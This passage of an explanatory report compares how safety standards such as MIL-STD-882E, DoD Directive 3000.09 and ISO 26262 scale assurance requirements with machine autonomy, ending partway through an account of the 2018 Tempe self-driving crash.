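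If a vehicle has a human operator, the safety case may make that person responsible for enforcing these limits. Removing the operator therefore gives the machine more to do, as the pairing principle would suggest. This mainly raises the assurance requirement, because the developer has to make more claims and support them with evidence. The definitions don't set a maximum failure rate.

Koopman and Widen's definitions also reverse the claim that safety is part of autonomy. They make one element of autonomy, the ability to recognise and enforce one's own limits, part of safety for any vehicle without a human to do it. In ALFUS terms, the vehicle would have to estimate its own shortfall as it drives. For example, an open garden gate could raise the mower's environmental requirement from 1 to 3 in the middle of a job, and the mower would have to detect the change.

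Noticing is difficult for systems that use machine learning, because they may not recognise that something important was missing from their training. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing. A car trained on it might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It might then drive on without detecting that anything was wrong.

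Engineers were already building machines that monitor themselves when ALFUS appeared. At NIST's 2007 workshop, Alex Zelinsky of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, described his systems, which continually checked their key parameters because nobody could yet build an autonomous system that never failed. If a parameter went outside tight bounds, the system shut down safely and alerted a human supervisor. These checks catch faults that affect a monitored parameter, but the worker in yellow might not affect any that are monitored.

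Shutting down can itself be dangerous. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders in San Francisco, a count that later rose to 74. None definitively led to an injury, but a car that stops in the road to avoid a crash can delay a fire engine. Koopman and Widen therefore define loss to include harmful effects on society as well as injuries and damage.

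They also argue that one overall risk target can hide who bears the harm. In one of their hypothetical cases, automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If a city had 100 road deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians, it would then have 50, including 40 pedestrians. The city would meet a target for total deaths but fail a separate limit for pedestrians. As with the mowers, an improvement in one place hides a problem in another when only the total is measured.

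Separate limits are stricter than a single target, but greater autonomy is not the reason for them. Koopman and Widen say the full scope of safety should apply to human drivers as well.

A drawback of such broad definitions is that almost anything could become a safety constraint. Koopman and Widen's examples of safety problems include robotaxis that draw passengers away from safer public transport, which no change to a car's sensors or software would fix. Stakeholders may also want incompatible things, such as a car that always pulls over when unsure and one that never blocks a lane. Koopman and Widen offer their definitions as the start of a discussion and accept that standards such as ISO 26262 might keep narrower ones.

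## United States military rules for autonomous software and weapons

The ALFUS framework ranks autonomy but doesn't specify how much analysis and testing a more autonomous machine needs. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a US military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, specifies this for software. Contractors must follow its software rules whenever the department includes the standard in their contract.

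The standard treats software separately from hardware because engineers can't estimate its failure rate in the same way. A brake maker can count how often earlier brakes of the same type failed, but developers usually write software for one application, so no such record exists. The standard therefore replaces the probability of failure with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware, and combines this with the severity of the possible harm.

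### Five categories of control

If the Army were developing a supply truck that could hit pedestrians, the truck's software could fall into any of the standard's five control categories, depending on the design.

| Category | What the software does | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1: autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing else can safely detect an error and intervene | Brakes for pedestrians, with no backup |
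| 2: semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | Brakes for pedestrians, with a separate emergency brake as backup |
| 3: redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | Proposes each movement for an operator to confirm, while several backups can stop the truck |
| 4: influential | Provides safety information, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it | Shows the driver which streets are usually busy |
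| 5: no safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety information | Stores fuel receipts |

A display can also be semi-autonomous if an operator must act on it immediately to prevent an accident. A screen that shows people behind the truck doesn't control it, but if the screen freezes, the driver may reverse into someone.

Unlike the SAE levels for cars, these categories depend on whether a person or a machine can catch an error in time. For example, software in a truck with nobody on board can count as semi-autonomous if the truck's emergency brake is independent, while software in a crewed jet can count as autonomous if its errors would cause a crash before the pilot could react.

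This is close to *p* in the mower calculation, the share of dangerous errors that a supervisor catches. But the categories reflect only whether a safeguard exists and has time to act. The truck's software could be in category 2 whether its remote operator catches 99% of errors or 50%.

### Control and severity

The Department of Defense sorts harm to people, property and the environment into four grades. For people and property, they are:

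- **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million
- **Marginal:** an injury that costs at least one day of work, or a loss of at least $100,000
- **Negligible:** a lesser injury or loss

These grades differ from the IET's, even where the names are the same. Losing a toe to the mower is probably marginal under the IET's grades, but it is critical under these because the disability is permanent.

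The standard's matrix combines severity with the control category to give a software criticality index, on which 1 is the strictest.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2: semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4: influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: no safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

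The index determines the minimum work that the developer must do.

| Index | What the developer must analyse | Safety-specific testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth |
| 4 | Nothing further | Yes |
| 5 | Nothing, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety | None |

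Hitting a pedestrian could be fatal, so it is classed as catastrophic. Software that only shows the driver which streets are busy has an index of 3. If the software proposes movements for an operator to confirm, the index is 2, and the developer must also analyse the design. If it brakes the truck by itself, the index is 1, and the developer must analyse the code as well. Removing the separate emergency brake makes the software autonomous instead of semi-autonomous, but the required work stays the same because the index is already 1, the strictest level.

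With software for the truck's folding mirrors, the worst outcome is a cracked mirror. This harm is negligible, so the index is 4 whether the software only gives the driver information about the mirrors or folds them with nobody able to intervene. At that index, the developer only has to run safety-specific tests.

The matrix therefore applies a limited version of the pairing principle, in which autonomy adds substantial work only where the possible harm is serious. Moving from influential to autonomous software makes the index three steps stricter for critical harm, two for catastrophic, one for marginal and none for negligible. The catastrophic column changes less than the critical one because it starts at a stricter level and reaches the strictest level sooner. The matrix also avoids placing heavy requirements on a robot vacuum cleaner, which would have an index of 4 despite working alone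 for hours.

### What the strictest level involves

An optional appendix to the standard suggests tasks such as arranging an independent review of the code, feeding the software values outside the expected range, testing how it responds to failures and repeating every test after a change. The armed services' software safety authorities (JS-SSA) give further guidance in *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

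If a programme doesn't complete the tasks required for index 1, the Department of Defense requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as "high". The manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the appropriate authority can accept the high risk. Incomplete work at index 2 counts as a "serious" risk, at index 3 as "medium" and at index 4 as "low".

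These labels come from a separate matrix that combines severity with probability. A catastrophic hazard is high risk if it is likely to happen at some point in an item's life, which means a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 in the standard's example figures. The truck's braking software would therefore get a pessimistic rating until the developer did the work to justify a better one.

Under the standard, greater autonomy raises only the assurance requirement. The matrix of severity and probability doesn't include autonomy, so the standard doesn't require a lower risk target when human supervision is removed. The software index also doesn't limit how often the software may fail, as a safety integrity level (SIL) would. The extra assurance work should leave fewer dangerous errors in the software, but the standard doesn't estimate how many fewer.

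The appendix comes closer to the mower calculation when it grades the risk from software defects that could contribute to a catastrophic or critical accident. The grade depends on how many independent safeguards remain, and a human action counts the same as an automatic interlock. The risk is high with no safeguards left, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. If a defect leaves the truck with an emergency brake and a remote operator who could stop it, the risk is medium, but removing the operator would make the same defect a serious risk.

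Applying this table requires some judgment, however. It rates a defect that directly causes negligible harm, such as a cracked mirror, as a serious risk, although the main risk matrix never rates negligible harm above medium.

Counting a person as equal to an interlock may also overstate how much protection the person provides. Elsewhere, the standard ranks safety measures by effectiveness, with engineered safeguards above warning devices, and signs, procedures and training last. It advises against relying on that last group alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical.

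### Attempts to replace the standard

The current standard is still based on the 2012 edition, which the department amended on 27 September 2023 (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The amendment adds the protection of civilians to the standard's aims and definitions, and none of the changes Hales lists affects the software matrix. In June 2026, a commercial catalogue still listed the amended version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as active and the most current.

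US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where practical, so a defence working group looked for a replacement. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, an SAE standard for system safety programmes. The group rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix.

By October 2024, a technical team had found 62 gaps in the military standard MIL-STD-882E (DeLuca and Vega, *MIL-STD-882E*, 2024). The Defense Department had not decided whether to revise, cancel or replace it. The Air Force would draft a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, only if the working group recommended one and the Defense Standardization Council approved.

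Autonomy is one reason for the interest in new rules. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* calls it "imperative" to develop safety engineering further as autonomous systems and artificial intelligence spread. One option is to borrow from the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, which sets its safety levels partly by how likely the driver is to avoid harm. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how to apply that standard in a military setting and notes that the military standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives little detail on how to match safety measures to each level of risk.

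### The 2007 guide for unmanned systems

MIL-STD-882E covers every kind of defence system. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) supplements that standard for machines with no operator on board. It consists largely of safety precepts, which are general goals that leave the choice of solution to the designer. Some cover programme management, others operation or design.

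The department encouraged programme managers to apply the precepts early, discuss them at design reviews and check whether the resulting designs reduced risk. It described the precepts as a minimum and invited managers to write new ones for risks the guide did not cover.

The guide also lists hazards that arise because nobody is on board or in direct control. A weapon might strike a target that is no longer hostile, where a person would have noticed the change and held fire. A robot sent into an unknown area could come back contaminated and endanger the people who retrieve it. Designers might use more hazardous components, such as powerful radio emitters, because they expect fewer people to be nearby.

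The department anticipated that some systems would have no human controller, so it used the term "authorized entity" for whoever or whatever directs the system, including another machine.

A defence group that later revised the guide considered it too permissive. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018) lists six critical gaps, and a fuller version of the briefing with the same title (Alex, 2018) explains each one.

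| Gap | What the group found |
|---|---|
| Definitions | The definition of an unmanned system differed from department policy, and terms such as "autonomous system", "human control" and "human judgment" had no definition |
| Authorised control | Autonomous systems could take over any function, and no guidance ensured a human in the loop at any level |
| Flexible autonomy | No precepts ensured timely safety upgrades as requirements changed |
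| Fail-safe autonomy | No precepts covered unreliable data feeds, enemy hacking or a system that takes over functions reserved for humans |
| Testing | No guidance covered safety tests of autonomous functions |
| Artificial intelligence | No guidance covered the safety analysis of AI |

The missing definitions matter because a rule that requires human control has little force if a contractor can decide what "human control" means.

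The group drafted new precepts to fill these gaps. The operator must be able to end a mission, and a weapon may engage only targets that a human has defined in advance. Newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. Under another precept, a weapon should fire only with the consent of a human or of a "control entity" that follows criteria set by the operator. If that entity can be a machine, a human might set the criteria hours earlier and have no part in the decision to fire.

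The precepts apply to unmanned systems in general and don't become stricter at each level of autonomy, but some matter more at high levels. For example, a requirement to validate newly learned behaviour doesn't affect a truck that never learns after delivery.

Demmick and Fornoff say that testing becomes harder as autonomy increases, and they cite an estimate that the difficulty grows exponentially. Their slides don't include data to support this, but the reason is plausible. A machine that makes more of its own decisions can enter more combinations of states, and testers can't try them all. The slides classify simple data processing as verifiable and machine learning as "non-verifiable".

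One problem with the military standard's software matrix is that it requires the most analysis where the available methods may be weakest. Reading the code of conventional software can reveal a dangerous error, but much of a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from training. A reviewer could read every line of an autonomous truck's code without learning how the truck will react to a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

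The group suggests placing separate, predictable software around the autonomous function. A human in the loop checks that a plan stays within its limits, and the simpler software takes over that check once the human leaves. In the truck, a learned program could choose the route while a short conventional program keeps the truck from exceeding walking pace near people. Testers would then have a smaller program to verify, although it would still depend on sensors that can detect people.

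The Department of Defense has since issued a successor to the 2007 guide, the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*.

### Directive 3000.09 and senior review

The Department of Defense has a further policy for weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

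The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive's terms differ from those in the software standard, MIL-STD-882E. Suppose a ship's gun selects incoming missiles and fires at them while a sailor watches with a stop button. Under the directive, the gun is autonomous even though the sailor can override it. But its software could count as semi-autonomous under the standard if the sailor has enough time to intervene.

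The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, unless an exemption applies. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering give the first approval, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

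| Hypothetical weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles under supervision | No | Supervised local defence against objects is exempt |
| The same gun on an uncrewed ship, with a remote supervisor | No | The 2023 revision exempts supervised defence of uncrewed vessels |
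| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is exempt |
| Drone that searches an area and chooses which tanks to attack | Yes | No exemption applies |
| Supervised sentry gun that selects people as targets | Yes | The exemption for supervised defence doesn't cover human targets |

The exemptions partly follow the same logic as the software matrix. A jammer can be highly autonomous without review because it is unlikely to kill anyone directly, and a supervised gun is exempt because the person supervising it might catch its errors.

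The exemption for supervised defence is harder to justify on safety grounds alone. It covers attacks that leave little time to respond, when a supervisor is least likely to catch an error. The targets must be objects, but a gun that mistakes an airliner for a missile could still kill hundreds of people. The better argument for the exemption is that a missile might sink the ship if the gun had to wait for approval of each shot.

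Testing requirements depend less on a weapon's autonomy than review requirements do. The directive requires rigorous verification and realistic tests for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It must also keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Developers must minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and after a software change they must check that safety features still work.

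The directive also requires stronger evidence when an unintended engagement could have worse consequences. A more destructive weapon should therefore need more convincing test results, even if it is no more autonomous.

### Approval without a measured failure rate

A critic could object that senior review doesn't establish how safe a weapon is. Three officials might approve both a weapon that attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 engagements and one that does so once in 100, because the directive doesn't set a maximum rate for such errors.

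Defenders of the review can reply that a precise limit would be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon engages the wrong target less than once in 1,000 uses, testers would need about 3,000 realistic engagements without such an error. That many live trials would be expensive, and simulations are only as accurate as their model of the battlefield. An enemy could also change tactics and make the results irrelevant. The military standard avoids assigning failure rates to individual software functions because of a similar lack of usable data.

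The reply is a good reason not to rely on a single number, but it doesn't justify having none. Testers can still measure how often a weapon misidentifies decoys or civilian vehicles in a trial, and the Department of Defense generally prefers representative numerical data to verbal estimates of probability when such data exist. Reviewers could set limits on the error rates in those trials while treating performance in war as uncertain. The review gives autonomous weapons more scrutiny than semi-autonomous ones, but without such limits, nobody can tell from an approval alone whether the weapon is any safer.

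## How removing the driver raises a car's required integrity level

US military rules require senior officials to review autonomous weapons but don't limit how often the weapons may fail. Carmakers follow limits on dangerous failures from ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, and these limits can become stricter when nobody is at the wheel. The standard is voluntary, but Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, notes that following it can help a manufacturer defend itself against a liability claim.

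ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) contains the rules for rating hazards. It belongs to the standard's second and current edition, which ISO has marked for revision. The third edition will come out in 2027 at the earliest, according to *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post by the safety certification company UL.

### How a hazard gets its level

Engineers give each dangerous malfunction an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (the lowest) to D. A hazard below A needs only ordinary quality management. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists losing the rear lights on both sides as ASIL A, losing the brake lights as ASIL B, and an airbag going off for no reason as ASIL D.

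The level depends on three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may be fatal). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, with higher ratings when the people involved are less likely to avoid harm after the malfunction happens. As a shortcut for combining the ratings, Schildbach adds the three digits. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, means no ASIL.

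Suppose a car's brakes stop working without warning in ordinary traffic. A crash could kill someone, so severity is S3. Drivers need their brakes on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. The integrity level then depends on how well the driver can cope, perhaps by pulling the parking brake or steering onto the verge.

| Controllability | Total | Level | Limit on random hardware faults |
|---|---|---|---|
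| C1: simply controllable | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B | One in about 1,140 years of driving |
| C2: normally controllable | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C | One in about 1,140 years of driving |
| C3: difficult or impossible to control | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D | One in about 11,400 years of driving |

If nobody can react, controllability is rated C3 and the required integrity level is D. Controllability corresponds to *p*, the share of errors that a supervisor catches in the mower calculation, except that engineers choose a class for it instead of estimating a number.

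Real brakes may already be rated ASIL D with a driver present. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) rated several car systems for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*. They rated a loss of braking ASIL D even assuming an attentive driver, presumably because a driver has few other ways to stop.

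The ratings did change for lane centring, which steers a car along its lane.

| Malfunction | Level 1, or Level 2 with an attentive driver | Level 2 with an inattentive driver | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too little, so the car leaves its lane | B | D | D |
| Steers the car out of its lane | D | D | D |
| Switches off without warning | B | D | D |
| Hands control over badly | B | D | D, if a person can take over at all |
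| Obstructs other systems in the car | B | D | D |

Four of the five malfunctions jump from B to D within Level 2, when the driver stops paying attention. Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives a D, so if severity and exposure stayed the same, the analysts must have moved these malfunctions from "simply controllable" straight to "difficult or impossible to control". Brewer and colleagues treated inattention as foreseeable misuse because human factors research suggests that a Level 2 driver may not always be able to take over immediately. The required integrity therefore depends more on the driver's readiness to act than on the SAE level.

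A malfunction that steers the car out of its lane is rated ASIL D throughout, probably because even an attentive driver may not have time to correct a sudden swerve.

However, using C3 for a driverless car is an assumption. Controllability in ISO 26262 covers the reactions of everyone involved, including passengers and people near the car, so a pedestrian's chance of getting out of the way could justify a lower class. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance for Levels 4 and 5, where a car may have no steering wheel or pedals, and chose C3 as the most conservative value. Carmakers seemed to be doing the same by 2016, according to *Challenges in architecting fully automated driving* (Mohan, Törngren and colleagues, 2016). For lower levels of automation, SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives a method and worked results for systems that control a car's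 motion, which should help different teams reach similar ratings.

### What ASIL D changes

Engineers measure random hardware faults in FIT, where one FIT is one fault in a billion hours. Schildbach gives limits of 100 FIT for ASIL B and C and 10 FIT for ASIL D. If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, 100 FIT allows 40 dangerous faults a year across the fleet and 10 FIT allows four.

As with a SIL, the limit applies to the total for all the parts that serve a safety goal, such as "prevent loss of braking".

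The hardware limit is the same for ASIL B and C and ten times stricter for D. A brake system that moves from C1 to C2 therefore needs more rigorous development but is allowed just as many random faults. The mower's limit, by contrast, tightened each time the owner's attention dropped.

For software, the ASIL determines how developers work instead of setting a failure rate, much like the software index in the US military standard. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), tables in the car standard mark each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither at a given level. In the table on handling software errors, the only mechanism highly recommended at ASIL C is graceful degradation, which means giving up some functions to keep the essential ones. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy, in which separate channels do the same job, is also highly recommended.

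Redundancy protects less well against software errors than against hardware faults. Schildbach cites research in which versions of the same program written by independent teams were likely to contain the same mistakes. Software also cannot be tested exhaustively, and he reports wide agreement that a good development process therefore matters most.

A driverless car also needs a different kind of redundancy. Many car systems switch themselves off when they detect a fault, which is safe if a driver can take over. Brewer and colleagues describe a "fail-operational" alternative with three controllers that vote, so that two working ones can overrule a faulty one. The system must still be able to reach a safe state if a second fault follows. ASIL D alone doesn't require a system to keep working after a fault. An airbag controller can meet ASIL D and still switch itself off because the car remains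 drivable, but a car moving at speed with nobody on board can't safely lose its steering.

Even for an ordinary car's brake system, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) derived eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*. Mohan and colleagues expected verification to grow with automation because higher ASILs call for more rigorous testing and every backup adds combinations of faults to test.

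A maker can sometimes rely on a part's record in earlier vehicles instead. Schildbach puts the highest acceptable incident rate at 100 FIT for ASIL B and 1 FIT for ASIL D. If no incidents occurred, the fleet of a million cars would need about 27 days of normal use to show with 95% confidence that a part meets the ASIL B limit, and seven and a half years for ASIL D. A newly designed driverless system has no record of that length.

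Moving to ASIL D therefore raises the integrity and assurance requirements but doesn't lower the risk target. With or without a driver, the aim of ISO 26262 is to avoid unreasonable risk, which the standard defines by society's moral judgment and not by a number. The target is also hard to see in practice. *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that the standard leaves the risk assessment implicit and merges risk reduction and integrity when engineers determine an ASIL.

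### Parts designed for a human driver

Under ISO 26262, a component takes on the highest ASIL of the safety goals it serves. Automating a vehicle can therefore raise the level required of parts designed before anyone planned to automate it. Brewer and colleagues rated a sudden loss of power steering ASIL B because the driver can still turn the wheel by hand. If a driverless car steers with the same electric motor, it can't steer when the motor fails, so the motor may need to meet ASIL D. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), carmakers will probably have to reanalyse such parts and pay for higher integrity.

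Mohan and colleagues, from Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the truck maker Scania, examined this problem for driverless trucks and buses when ISO 26262 still applied only to passenger cars. They warned that existing safety goals might receive higher ASILs because no human was present or because the vehicle would operate in a different context.

Mohan and colleagues compared five designs for automating a truck, ranging from a robot that sits in the driver's seat and works the pedals to a truck designed from scratch. The robot would leave the truck unchanged, but it would need sensors for the strange noises, vibrations and smoke that a human driver notices. Drivers detect faults that the truck's own electronics miss, so without a driver, that detection would need a component and a safety requirement. Mohan and colleagues concluded that designs which leave the existing truck unchanged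 have hidden complexity, and that makers would eventually have to integrate the automation more deeply. Their argument is qualitative, so it doesn't show how many safety goals would change or by how much.

Carmakers can avoid some of the extra cost. If two sufficiently independent parts can each meet a requirement, ISO 26262 allows a lower ASIL for each. Brewer and colleagues suggest, for example, that a car could steer by braking the wheels on one side if its steering motor fails. This works only if a single fault, such as a dead power supply, can't disable both the steering motor and the brakes.

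### When every part works

Suppose a driverless car on a motorway sees a stop sign in a roadside advertisement, mistakes it for a real one and brakes hard. The car behind runs into it. The camera, computer and brakes all worked, so there was no fault for a backup to detect.

ISO 26262 is of little help here because it covers malfunctions and excludes what ISO calls nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. Schildbach considers this a minor gap for a traditional system such as an airbag, but a major challenge for a car that has to interpret its surroundings.

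Mohan and colleagues cite US figures of about one injury crash per 50,000 hours of driving. If a driverless car had 20 safety goals at ASIL D, random hardware faults reached the 10 FIT limit for each goal, and every fault injured someone, these faults would cause roughly one injury crash per 5 million hours, or 1% of the human rate. If the car had injury crashes at the same rate as human drivers, the other 99% would have other causes, including software errors, misread scenes and the mistakes of other road users.

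Four other documents cover parts of this gap.

ISO 21448, the source of the four-factor formula for the accepted rate of harm, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Its current edition dates from 2022. Developers using it look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a picture of a road sign, and then improve the system or restrict where it can drive. NHTSA has applied an earlier version to a Level 3 automated motorway system. *Risk Management Core* notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for judging the seriousness of a hazard, rather than introducing a new method.

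ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers vehicle functions that use AI, including the data used to train and test them. In the motorway example, the developers would have to ask whether both the training and test images included signs on posters.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is a standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes it as non-prescriptive, meaning that it doesn't dictate a design. The developer could solve the poster problem with better maps, a second type of sensor or more training, but would have to identify the hazard and give evidence that the chosen solution works.

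The broadest of the four is ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). It gives guidance on the safety of a complete automated driving system, from choosing risk acceptance criteria to monitoring after launch, and includes an annex on AI. A maker could use it to compare the expected number of crashes from false braking with an overall limit, and to check whether cars on the road stay within that limit. According to ISO, the first edition applies to Levels 3 and 4. A working group has already drafted the second edition.

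These documents mainly raise the assurance requirement. Under ISO/TS 5083, makers also define how much risk is acceptable. This could lead to a stricter risk target, but a maker could equally choose the safety record of human drivers as its target.

### No level above D

A weakness of the ASIL scale is that it cannot distinguish high autonomy from full autonomy. In the lane-centring ratings, each malfunction has the same ASIL at SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5. A shuttle that runs only on one quiet street can receive the same ASIL D for its steering as a car that can drive anywhere.

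This is partly what we should expect from the pairing principle. If C3 means that nobody can intervene, *p* is already zero, and adding autonomy can't remove any more supervision. The open-road car's steering needs stricter requirements only if failures are more dangerous there or happen in more situations.

But the scale may not reflect those differences either, because severity and exposure also have a highest class. A crash that could kill one person and a crash that could kill 40 are both S3. Mohan and colleagues point out that heavy vehicles can do great damage and may carry hazardous cargo, yet a driverless fuel tanker that loses its brakes can't be rated higher than ASIL D. IEC 61508 has a higher level, SIL 4, while the hardware limit for ASIL D only matches the strict end of SIL 3.

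Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, propose keeping controllability but adding a rating for how reliably a vehicle hands control to its own backup systems and reaches a safe state in time. This "transferability" rating runs from T0, for a seamless transition, to T3, for no workable fallback. A driverless truck with an excellent backup would then get a different rating from one with a poor backup, although both get C3 under the present method. Another measure, predictability, would reflect how easily pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

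The proposal also distinguishes what a vehicle was designed to do from what it can do in a given place. A truck might be designed with a T0 fallback that relies on pulling onto the hard shoulder. In roadworks with no shoulder, it might only be able to stop in its lane, which could make it T2. Under the proposal, a gap of two classes invalidates the claim for those conditions, so the maker would have to change the design or keep the truck away from such roads.

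To justify claiming a class, a maker would report the lower end of a confidence interval, not just a success rate. If engineers trigger a fault 300 times and the truck reaches a safe state every time, they can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. Two makers could still mean different things by T1, because Shinde and colleagues leave the thresholds for each class to be set for different vehicles and conditions. They offer the classes as a supplement for standards bodies to consider, and ISO 26262 does not currently use them.

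### Safe functions and safe vehicles

Another problem is that an ASIL applies to a function's safety goal, while passengers and pedestrians need the whole vehicle to be safe. A maker could give every function the correct level, meet all the resulting requirements, and still overlook a dangerous combination of functions.

The ratings depend on assumptions about the rest of the car. Brewer and colleagues rated unintended sideways movement ASIL B when the brakes caused it and ASIL D when the steering did. They assumed that if the brakes were at fault, the steering would still work and the driver could use it to correct the car's path. The B rating is reasonable on that assumption, but it would no longer hold if the same electrical fault also disabled the steering, or if the car had no driver.

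Risk also accumulates across functions. Each ASIL D safety goal has a limit of 10 FIT, so a car with 50 such goals could total up to 500 FIT, five times the limit for a single ASIL B goal. Adding automation usually adds functions, so the total can rise even if every function meets its own limit.

The scope of ISO 26262 includes interactions between systems, and the lane-centring study rated one, a malfunction in which the lane-centring system obstructs other systems in the car. Engineers also have to show that software components on the same computer can't corrupt each other's memory or use up each other's processing time. Schildbach notes that this is harder in automated vehicles, which tend to run many functions on a central computer.

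This reply works only for known interactions that involve a malfunction. It doesn't cover two functions that each work as specified but are dangerous together, such as when one brakes for an object ahead while another plans to steer around it at full speed. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reflects a similar limit by grouping functional safety, SOTIF and UL 4600 as process measures, which concern how developers reduce risk, and treating the driving system's safety performance separately. Developing a steering system to ASIL D provides good evidence that the steering will respond to commands, but the maker needs other evidence that the commands will be safe.

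## The 2018 Tempe crash and the limits of human supervision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software misinterpreted its sensor data, and the person employed to correct its mistakes was looking away from the road. The car's brakes and steering worked and its system reported no sensor failures, so this was not the kind of malfunction that ISO 26262 covers.

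The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. It drove itself around an 11.2-mile loop while an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

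### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
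| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object with no past movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a record, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

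At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that this was no longer possible. Avoiding her would then have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³.

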